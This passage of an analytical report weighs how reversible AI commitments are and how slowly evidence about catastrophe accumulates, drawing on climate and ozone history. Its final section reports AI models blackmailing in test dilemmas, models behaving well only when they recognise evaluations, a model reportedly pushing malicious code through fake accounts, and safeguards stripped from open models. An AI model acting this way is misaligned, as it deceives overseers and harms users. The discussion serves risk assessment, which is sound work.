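The climate models could express permanence as a rate, such as the share of a gas that decays each year. AI has no comparable figure, and people use "irreversible" both for a file with a million copies and for a law that a parliament could amend within a year. It is more useful to ask how much reversing a commitment would cost, how long it would take, and who could do it.

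A model that runs only on its developer's computers is fairly easy to withdraw. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order forced the company to disable both models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check each user's nationality in real time, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. By 1 July the government had relaxed the order and Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

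The withdrawal took hours and the return less than three weeks, and customers could use Anthropic's other models in the meantime. But a developer that can withdraw a model may not want to. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. The company believed that the government was reacting to a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards that had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities in a demonstration. One withdrawal under orders is little evidence of how often developers would withdraw a model by choice.

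### Published and stolen weights

Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. The developer can delete its own download page, but Bengio and colleagues point out that people can still get copies that others have stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a correction, whereas a company that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for all users at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from a single website, and that people have modified thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

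In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute lists what a developer has "lost permanently" after publishing a model's weights, including the ability to detect misuse, control who has access and withdraw the model. The institute also notes that permanence benefits users because no provider can change or discontinue their model, an assurance that Anthropic's customers did not have in June.

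The theft of a model's weights can't be undone either, because the owner could never confirm that the thief had deleted every copy. But far fewer people may be able to use the model than after a public release. A thief who wants an advantage over rivals has a reason to keep the weights private, and still needs powerful computers to run them. This reasoning is based on how files and incentives work, not on a record of thefts.

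Keeping a model closed delays the loss of control over its capabilities, but other developers may soon publish an equally capable open model. Several groups have measured how many months earlier the best closed models performed as well as today's best open ones. The table includes results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Measurement | Published | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
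| Epoch AI, general capability | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyberattack skills of models released from January to September 2025 | July 2026 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, cyberattack skills of two models released in 2026 | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyberattack skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The measured lag between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune models to public benchmarks, so the private ones are probably the better guide. The lag was similar in 2024. According to SemiAnalysis, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's GPT-4o that December, seven months after GPT-4o's release. AISI warns that its own figures do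 not predict whether open models will reproduce the large jump in cyber capability that two closed models made in April 2026.

In August 2025 Epoch AI also found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the leading models within a year. Together these findings give a rough timetable. When a capability first appears in a closed model, the developer can switch the model off. Within three to ten months, an open model has the same capability, and only the owners of large computers can limit its use. After about a year, it runs on home computers.

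The lag also affects how much difference one developer's restraint makes. The earlier release example put the loss from a dangerous model at 60, which assumed that nobody else would publish an equally dangerous one. If another developer will do so four months later anyway, holding back prevents only four months of harm. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, nobody holds back. Someone with authority over many developers could prevent much more harm than any one of them.

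Governments are the obvious candidates to restrict open-weight models, but they can only stop future releases. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Graham Webster (2026) reads a July 2026 speech by Xi Jinping as support for both openness and control, and concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance them. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House reviews certain closed models for cyber risk under a voluntary scheme that reportedly leaves out open ones.

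The harm from a model whose weights cannot be recalled is not always permanent, because software companies can repair the flaws it is able to exploit. AISI values the lag because it gives defenders time to make these repairs, but they have to be quick. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

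### Training methods

Training methods are even harder to take back than weights, because people remember them. A developer can keep a method secret, but its staff may leave, and competitors may discover the same method or train their own models on its model's answers. Open models from developers outside the leading companies match those companies' results within months. This is only indirect evidence of how long secrecy lasts, since these developers may have learned the companies' methods or found others. Withholding a method therefore probably delays others by months rather than years.

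A known method is of little use without computing power, so whoever controls the chips could restrict its use for a while. That restriction weakens as smaller computers become able to do the same work.

### Data centres and chips

The owner of a data centre can easily reverse the danger it poses by switching it off today, but can never recover most of what it cost to build. With published model weights, the danger is the part that is hard to reverse.

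The largest data centre operating in October 2026, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales grow steadily at that rate, chips sold in the past 12 months make up 60 percent of all the AI computing power ever sold, and a government that waits a year to decide on limits will find that companies have sunk money into more than twice as much capacity as when it began waiting.

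Much of this capacity could still serve another purpose. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models an AI company that divides its chips among serving customers, capability research and safety research. In the scenario, half the chips go to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. A pause in capability research would free that half for safety research or for serving customers. Fisher and Narain define capital as sunk if society cannot convert it to another use, so by their definition the chips are sunk only if society wants much less AI of every kind.

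Money already spent can make later limits harder to impose. Suppose, with invented figures, that a data centre would earn 50 a year, cost 20 a year to run and need another 25 a year to repay its construction. Before it is built, a yearly charge of just over 5 would stop the project. Once it exists, its owner will close it only if the charge exceeds 30. Investors may also lobby against the charge, but how much this would affect AI policy is conjecture.

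### Dependence on AI

Schools, hospitals and companies may reorganise their work around AI until they can no longer manage without it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, represent this with a fixed probability that an industry cannot switch back after a disaster. For example, they suggest, without offering data, that secondary schools may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning.

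Some established technologies have been easier to replace than others. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, notes that governments moved industry away from freon and leaded petrol once the harms were clear, even though the alternatives then cost more. Petrol cars and light-water nuclear reactors were harder to replace. People have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more than electric ones, but drivers have only recently begun to switch in large numbers. Light-water reactors became dominant after the developers of nuclear submarines chose them, and other designs fell behind.

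In both of the difficult cases, the alternative was much less developed, which made switching expensive. For AI, the cost of going back will depend on whether organisations keep the older way of working usable, for example by employing people who can still do the task themselves. The June withdrawal did not test this, since customers lost two models rather than AI as a whole.

In Gans's model, more research on the leading technology can improve it until its benefits outweigh its harms, and holding companies liable for damage often works better than a ban. Gans therefore does not conclude that governments should ban risky technologies early. This argument is weaker for a technology that could do more damage than any company could pay for.

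### Loss of human control

Gan defines the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, so its permanence is assumed rather than derived from the model. Gan takes the scenario's probability from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's worked example, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent over 18 months of full-speed development, starting when AI can fully automate software engineering. That is an average hazard of about 8 percent a month, a figure based on judgement rather than measurement.

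Smaller losses of control need not be permanent. If a system ignores instructions but runs only on its developer's machines, the developer can cut the power. If it has copied itself elsewhere, recovering it is as hard as recovering stolen weights. If hospitals and banks rely on it, switching it off would itself cause harm. Whether a loss of control can be reversed may thus depend on earlier commitments that looked harmless at the time.

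### What delay can make permanent

A country that slows its AI development may lose its lead over a rival. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. These estimates are also judgements, although the measured lag of the best open models, many of them Chinese, is similar.

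The leader could recover some of the lost time. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples every year, and quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of research. Suppose the leader stops capability research for the first 12 months and then gives it the usual half of its chips. On these assumptions, development that would have taken 18 months takes about 11, because the company has many more chips when it resumes. It therefore finishes five months late instead of twelve. This calculation assumes that chips keep arriving during the pause. It also leaves out anything the rival does with its temporary advantage, the effects of which could outlast the delay.

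Deaths that occur during a delay in AI cannot be undone. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1 percent of those deaths, delaying its arrival by one year would mean 600,000 more deaths, and if it would prevent 10 percent, 6 million more. The share it would prevent is conjecture. The estimate also depends on what is delayed, because slowing the development of new models would not necessarily stop doctors from using existing ones.

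### How Europe postponed its own rules

Critics of early regulation fear that a rule will remain after the reasons for it have gone. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024, offers a partial test of this fear. Its requirements for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose staff, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The deadline for systems built into regulated products moved back a year, to 2 August 2028.

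Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* dates the proposal for these changes to November 2025, and the law firm Steptoe says they took effect on 27 July 2026. Postponing the rules therefore took about eight months and was completed six days before the original deadline.

They acted because the preparations were late, not because they had learned AI was less dangerous. National authorities were not ready, and neither were the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

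Lawmakers changed the dates more readily than the requirements. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly bought time. The existing bans and the duties on developers of general-purpose models stayed in force. The amending regulation also relaxed a duty to train staff in AI and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

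This is good evidence that lawmakers can quickly postpone an AI rule that hasn't taken effect. It is weaker evidence that they can undo a rule that has been in force for years, after companies have paid to comply and regulators have built careers on enforcing it. The American order of June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, so it doesn't settle that question either.

The postponement will have some lasting effects. If a company puts the first unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. The additional 16 months let more systems qualify for this exemption, though many AI products change often and could lose it.

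Europe also took much longer to create its AI rules than to postpone them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act will not apply in full until August 2028. This difference favours starting early, as slow-changing energy systems do in the climate models. A government can postpone a rule within months if it proves unnecessary, but if it waits for proof of danger before drafting one, open models may already have the dangerous capability by the time the rule applies.

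### The commitments compared

| Commitment | Cost of reversing it | Time needed | Who could reverse it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting a closed model | Lost use and sales | Hours to withdraw | Developer, or a government by order | Observed in one case, June 2026 |
| Publishing weights | No payment would be enough | Never; open models match closed ones in about 3 to 10 months | Nobody, though governments can stop later releases | Lag measured; permanence follows from copying |
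| Theft of weights | No payment would guarantee it | Never with certainty | At most the thief | Reasoning, without a count of thefts |
| Spread of training methods | Nobody can make people forget | Never; secrecy probably lasts months | Nobody, though owners of chips can limit use | Inferred from the lag of open models |
| Data centres and chips | Most of the construction cost | Immediate to switch off; the money is gone | Owners and governments | Growth estimated from sales; effect on later policy is conjecture |
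| Dependence on AI | Rises as alternatives fall behind | Possibly decades | Users and governments together | A few historical cases; conjecture for AI |
| Loss of human control | Unlimited in the worst case | Never, by definition | Nobody, by definition | Conjecture |
| Lost lead over a rival | More computing power for research | 7 of 12 months recovered in one calculation | The former leader, if the rival allows it | Expert judgement and a model |
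| Deaths during a delay | Nothing can reverse them | Never | Nobody | Deaths counted; the share AI would prevent is conjecture |
| AI rules that do not yet apply | Money already spent on compliance | About 8 months | Lawmakers | Observed in one case, the European Union |
| AI rules in force for years | Unknown | Unknown | Lawmakers | Conjecture |

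## How slowly evidence about catastrophe accumulates

Waiting helps only if the evidence arrives before the decision matters, and the hedging models assumed it would arrive by a set date, such as 2020 or 2035. The history of climate science suggests that learning can take much longer. Years without a first disaster are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

### Climate sensitivity since 1979

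In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science for governments, gave the same range. Its latest full assessment, in 2021, narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. The ranges are not strictly comparable, because the IPCC gives its ranges a probability of at least two in three and Charney's committee gave no probability. Still, anyone who decided at the 1990 White House conference to wait until the range had halved would have waited 31 years.

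Economists have tried to calculate how long such learning should take. In 1999 David Kelly and Charles Kolstad modelled a planner who watches temperatures to learn the heat capacity of the ocean, and found that it takes about 90 years. Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, applied the same approach to climate sensitivity. In their model, each year's warming since pre-industrial times is

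Tₜ = βTₜ₋₁ + κ log₂(M/M₀) + ν,

where M/M₀ is the concentration of greenhouse gases relative to its pre-industrial level, κ is a known constant and ν is random weather, with a standard deviation σ of 0.11°C. The planner does not know β, the share of one year's warming that carries over to the next. Climate sensitivity is κ/(1 − β).

Each year the planner revises its beliefs about β using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. The precision of the estimate (one divided by its variance) rises by T²/σ² each year. If the weather were twice as variable, the planner would need four times as many years of data at the same temperature to reach the same precision.

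High sensitivities are harder to measure because, in that range, a small difference in β makes a large difference to sensitivity. A sensitivity of 2.76°C corresponds to a β of 0.65, and 4.26°C to 0.77. Sensitivities of 5°C and 6.5°C correspond to βs of 0.81 and 0.85, which are only about a third as far apart. Telling 5°C from 6.5°C therefore takes roughly eight times as much data as telling 2.76°C from 4.26°C. On average, the planner needs about 80 years to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, all values more than 5 percent from the true sensitivity.

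Learning takes far longer if the planner does not know κ either. In *The Climate Change Learning Curve*, Andrew Leach found that it could take thousands of years when the persistence of warming and the effect of carbon are both unknown. A warm decade might mean that carbon has a strong effect, or that past warming fades slowly. The planner can tell these explanations apart only when temperature and carbon move differently, and they have mostly risen together.

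It is a standard statistical result that if the two explanatory variables have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimate is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.95 therefore multiplies the data needed for the same precision by about 10, and one of 0.99 by about 50. If evidence arrives at a steady rate, an estimate that would take 80 years with uncorrelated variables would take about 4,000 years at a correlation of 0.99.

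### Learning enough to decide

A government may not need a precise estimate of climate sensitivity. Kelly and Tan also asked how soon the planner could reject a sensitivity more than 1.5°C above its current best estimate. In their model, these extreme values are the main reason to cut emissions early. On average, the planner can reject them with 99 percent confidence after about 9 years and with 99.9 percent confidence after about 15. In a version with a slowly warming ocean, the averages are 16 and 24 years. The planner can learn that a disaster is unlikely without waiting for one, because ordinary years are good evidence against extreme values.

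Learning makes waiting more valuable. Compared with a world where the planner knows how sensitive the climate is to carbon, uncertainty lowers the best initial emissions by 38 percent without learning and by 19 percent with it. But the planner can rule out high sensitivities quickly only if the climate is fairly insensitive to carbon. If the true sensitivity is high, ruling out still higher values can take 90 years or more.

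Kelly and Tan's learning times are probably too short for the real world. In their simulations, which start in 2005, the planner's 95 percent range for climate sensitivity is less than 1°C wide by 2015 if the true value is 2.76°C. The IPCC's 2021 range, given with at least 90 percent confidence, was still 2 to 5°C. Climate scientists have many more unknown parameters to estimate than the planner, who has only one.

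Karp and Zhang (2006), in *Regulation with anticipated learning about environmental damages*, are more optimistic. Their regulator learns about the harm from warming rather than about the climate's sensitivity. Even if it greatly underestimates the harm at first, it learns fast enough to keep the stock of greenhouse gases near the best path. However, the regulator knows that damage grows with the square of the distance from a harmless level, so it can infer from mild harm today how bad severe harm will be later. Mild harm would be much less informative about a danger that appears only beyond a threshold.

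### What quiet years reveal

Suppose that the world is either safe or dangerous, and that a dangerous world produces a disaster at a rate of λ per year. A safe world never produces one. The chance of t quiet years is then 1 in a safe world and e^(−λt) in a dangerous one. By Bayes's rule,

odds of danger after t quiet years = initial odds × e^(−λt),

where the odds are the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety. Each quiet year therefore lowers the logarithm of the odds by λ. Acemoglu and Lensman use the same rule in their model of AI adoption.

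If the initial probability of danger is 20 percent, the odds are 0.25. At a rate of 5 percent a year, ten quiet years reduce them to 0.15, or a probability of about 13 percent. The table shows how the result depends on the rate.

| Yearly rate of disaster in a dangerous world | Probability of danger after 10 quiet years | Quiet years needed to reach 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 18 percent | 321 |
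| 5 percent | 13 percent | 64 |
| 20 percent | 3 percent | 16 |
| 50 percent | 0.2 percent | 6 |

A high rate speeds up learning only because disasters would happen sooner. For the probability that the world is dangerous to fall from 20 percent to 1 percent, the odds must fall by a factor of about 25, so the quiet period must be long enough that a dangerous world would have only a 4 percent chance of surviving it. At every rate in the table, a dangerous world would therefore have a 96 percent chance of disaster before the quiet period ended.

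A government might settle for less certainty and drop its plans for precaution once the probability of danger fell below 10 percent. At a rate of 5 percent a year, it would need 16 years without a disaster, and the chance of a disaster during that time would be 11 percent.

Not knowing the rate makes learning slower, much as the second unknown parameter does in Leach's model. If a dangerous world is equally likely to have a rate of 1 percent or 20 percent, it takes about 252 quiet years for the probability of danger to fall to 1 percent. It would take 31 if the rate were known to be 10.5 percent, the average of the two. The early quiet years mostly rule out the high rate, but later ones are only weak evidence against the low rate, because a world with a 1 percent rate is also quiet in most years.

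The rate may also rise as a technology becomes more powerful. If it is 0.5 percent a year for eight years and 5 percent a year for the next two, ten years without a catastrophe would lower the probability of danger only from 20 to 18 percent, because most of those years came before the technology could do much harm.

Other evidence can provide reassurance much faster. If a safe system always passes a test and a dangerous one passes only 4 percent of the time, a pass would be as reassuring as 64 years without a catastrophe, assuming a dangerous system has a 5 percent chance of causing one each year.

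### AI capability and AI catastrophe

People have recently learned a great deal about what AI can do. In December 2024, the median estimate in a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes similar surprises. Todd had forecast that the best AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

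Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress, as they did on one benchmark that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses. The same analysis found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. Short-term results can therefore test some long-term views about capability.

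They are a much weaker test of views about harm. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams on a virology troubleshooting test.

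Researchers can give a new model the virology test as soon as they have access to it. Checking the forecast about epidemics would take far longer. Ten years without such an epidemic would raise the odds in favour of a yearly risk of 0.3 percent, rather than 1.5 percent, by only 13 percent. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 250 years without one.

Learning about capability does affect estimates of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey that asked its expert panel about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 1 percent chance by 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 5 percent if it is rapid. News of rapid progress should therefore worry these experts more, but it would leave most of their uncertainty about catastrophe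 unresolved.

### Whether forecasters have converged

Earlier attempts to reach agreement about the risk had little success. From June to October 2022 the institute held the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it describes in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts, and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9 percent.

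The institute then assembled 22 people who disagreed specifically about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, at 0.12 percent. Participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about 1 percentage point, and neither group moved far towards the other during the study.

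Quiet years alone would not settle this dispute. Suppose the two figures are roughly each group's probability that the world is dangerous, and both groups agree that a dangerous world produces disasters at a rate of 5 percent a year. The concerned group would need 107 quiet years to reach the probability at which the sceptics began. By then the sceptics' odds would have fallen by the same factor, so the two groups' odds would still differ by a factor of about 200. Only evidence that the groups expect with different probabilities can bring them closer.

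The forecasting records of experts and superforecasters have not shown which group to trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared their forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had performed about equally well overall. More questions resolve by 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that most of the existential risk forecasts for that date were very low.

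The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel shows closer agreement, at least about AI's importance. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists forecast AI's impact by 2040, a question they had also answered nine months earlier. They used a ten-level scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The table combines their answers with results from the May and June survey.

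| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Average expected impact of AI by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 |
| The same, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| Year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success | 2030 | 2028 |
| Year when most panelists will agree that AI can outperform skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, if they ever do | 2050 | 2047 |
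| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage | 62 percent | 70 percent |
| Chance that the US, UK or EU restricts the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 | 50 percent | 50 percent |

The gap in expected impact halved in nine months, mainly because superforecasters raised their estimates. Only the first two rows of the table measure convergence, since the others show how close the groups were at a single time. The superforecasters also considered a serious AI accident or attack more likely than the experts did, so they were not less worried on every question.

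It is less clear whether the two groups agree about catastrophe, because the institute's summary of the survey gives only the experts' estimates for one that kills more than 10 percent of humanity. Without any assumption about the speed of progress, the experts put the probability at 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). When the institute asked four leading AI models a similar question in September 2026, their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. The estimates differed even though an AI model had matched superforecasters two months earlier on the institute's forecasting benchmark, which uses questions with known answers.

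Some experts give much higher figures for smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, and the panel judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. The lower threshold probably explains only part of the difference, because the institute's experts implied a chance of roughly 16 percent that any AI-driven event would kill 50 people or do 100 billion dollars of damage by 2031.

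The next few years will test these near-term forecasts fairly well. If none of the 18 risks has led to such an outcome by the end of 2030, the higher estimates will look doubtful. But if no catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, that would favour a forecast of 0.3 percent over one of 10 percent by a factor of only 1.1.

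## When new evidence points the wrong way

A government that waits for evidence sometimes ends up further from the truth, though it expects to get closer. In 2008 Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster (who built the two-period model described earlier) used the term "negative learning" for new information that leads scientific beliefs away from what later proves correct. An unlucky run of data can mislead people for a while until more data corrects the error, but in negative learning more data can make them surer of the mistake.

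### Ozone and the Antarctic ice

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, could seriously deplete the ozone layer. By 1976 consumers were boycotting aerosol sprays, some firms had switched to substitutes, and production had fallen sharply. Chemists then measured the reactions between the gases more precisely, and the models began to predict less damage. By 1984 the projected ozone loss was only 2 to 4 percent if emissions stayed at their 1980 level. Nobody had yet observed a fall in total ozone, and many governments decided to wait and learn.

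The paper announcing the Antarctic ozone hole appeared in May 1985. Neil Harris, an atmospheric scientist who was then a graduate student, recalls in an AIP oral history that modelling studies still left out heterogeneous chemistry, the reactions that occur on the surfaces of particles. Modellers had assumed these reactions were too slow to matter. Ozone loss outside the polar regions was also larger than the models had predicted. Scientists had learned more about the reactions their models included, while the overall forecast got worse.

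The most reassuring projection lasted only about a year, and 11 years passed between the first warning and the discovery of the ozone hole. Historians disagree about whether the hole was decisive for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, but it strongly influenced the agreements that followed. In *Learning about ozone depletion* (2008), Paul Crutzen and Michael Oppenheimer cite the episode as evidence that scientific learning can mislead policymakers, particularly when scientists combine limited observations with simplified models of a complex system.

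The West Antarctic ice sheet is a slower and less certain case. *West Antarctic Ice Sheet collapse* (2008) recounts that John Mercer proposed in 1978 that climate change could make a large part of it collapse rapidly and raise sea levels by 5 metres. During the 1990s scientists came to think the ice sheet was less vulnerable. Then sections of the Larsen ice shelf, elsewhere in Antarctica, broke up quickly, and by the early 2000s new observations had revived the concern. The models had left out some of the processes that seem to govern how ice sheets move.

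The reassurance lasted roughly a decade. Observations directly contradicted the ozone models, but the ice sheet has not collapsed, so the 1990s estimates can be called wrong only by comparison with later ones. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster thought the lower estimates might have made some policymakers feel less urgency, but nobody had studied this in detail.

They also included forecasts of nuclear power, but these look more like slow learning than learning in the wrong direction. In the mid-1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission's lowest forecast of the world's nuclear capacity in 2000 was 4.5 times too high. A decade later the International Atomic Energy Agency's lowest forecast was still 40 percent too high. The forecasts improved, though the later one covered fewer years.

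### How a model grows surer of a mistake

Under Bayes's rule, a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever the data are, and the other hypotheses share all the probability.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a dam will hold when the reservoir is full. The engineer thinks the wall is either strong and will hold or weak and will burst, and considers these equally likely. In fact the wall has a hidden crack near the top. It bends like a strong wall while the water is low, but it will burst when the water reaches the crack. The engineer takes five readings at low water, each three times as likely from a strong wall as from a weak one.

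| Hypothesis | Start, crack left out | After five readings | Start, crack included | After five readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong wall, will hold | 50 percent | 99.6 percent | 49.5 percent | 97.6 percent |
| Weak wall, will burst | 50 percent | 0.4 percent | 49.5 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Cracked wall, will burst | 0 | 0 | 1 percent | 2.0 percent |

An engineer who leaves out the crack starts with a 50 percent probability that the dam will burst and ends with 0.4 percent, even though the dam is certain to burst. The arithmetic is correct, and more readings at low water would only push the figure closer to zero.

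Giving the crack an initial probability of 1 percent doesn't prevent this, but it keeps the probability of a burst from falling below about 2 percent, because the engineer can't tell a cracked wall from a strong one by the readings. If a burst would cost 1 million dollars and a repair that prevents it costs 10,000, an engineer who included the crack should pay for the repair, while one who left it out will decide against it. To learn more about whether the wall is cracked, the engineer needs evidence that a crack would change, such as a scan of the upper wall.

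Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster simulated the same kind of omission in a version of DICE, the model behind the hedging tax described earlier. Once the simulated planet warms by more than 1°C, an additional feedback appears, which eventually raises the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide by 40 percent. The planner, whose model omits this feedback, watches temperatures from 2000 to 2040, revises its estimate of climate sensitivity, and discovers the feedback only in 2100.

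In most of the simulations the planner blamed the extra warming on high climate sensitivity, and so overestimated sensitivity. Its forecasts of future warming were still too low, because warming from the feedback doesn't grow the way warming from a higher sensitivity would. Forecasts 100 years ahead became less accurate between 2000 and 2080, despite 80 more years of data.

The planner therefore cut emissions too little, at an expected cost of 1.1 trillion dollars in 1995 prices. When the missing feedback instead reduced the eventual warming by 30 percent, the planner cut emissions too much, but the expected cost was only 10 billion dollars. These figures compare the planner with one who knew about the feedback from the start, so they measure the cost of the omission, not of the learning. The simulations are evidence that the two mistakes can have very unequal costs, but the ratio of about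 110 to 1 doesn't carry over to other dangers, because the feedbacks were invented and differed in size.

### False reassurance about AI

Good behaviour by a weak AI system is little evidence of how a system will behave once it gains dangerous capabilities. A system that cannot copy itself to another computer will not do so, whether or not it would try if it could. Its record may still reveal something about its tendencies, since a badly behaved system might misbehave in small ways first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that dangerous capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

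A developer can respond by limiting the scope of its conclusion. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, Anthropic argued in 2025 that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible, and that this also applied to future models within a specified scope (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Such a limit works only if the developer can recognise the threshold before a model crosses it.

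Training can also improve a test score without making a model much safer elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Anthropic models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could advance its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of trials. After training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, it misbehaved in 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the examples also contained good ethical reasoning, and to about 1 percent with more of these examples.

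But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was trained on such cases and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than its successors. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer does not want) harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

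Training a system on cases similar to those in a test can make a pass much weaker evidence of safety. In the earlier example, a dangerous system passed only 4 percent of the time, so a pass was as reassuring as 64 years without a catastrophe. If such training raises the dangerous system's pass rate to 90 percent, a pass is only as reassuring as about two years without a catastrophe. It should lower a 20 percent probability of danger to 18 percent, but someone who doesn't know about the training would lower it to 1 percent.

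Models that recognise tests cause a similar problem, since they may behave well only when they believe they are being tested. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. After one of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute disagreed about why newer models behaved better than the one involved, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation was better training, and the other was that the newer models recognised they were being evaluated. Both explanations predict good scores, so more good scores cannot show which is correct.

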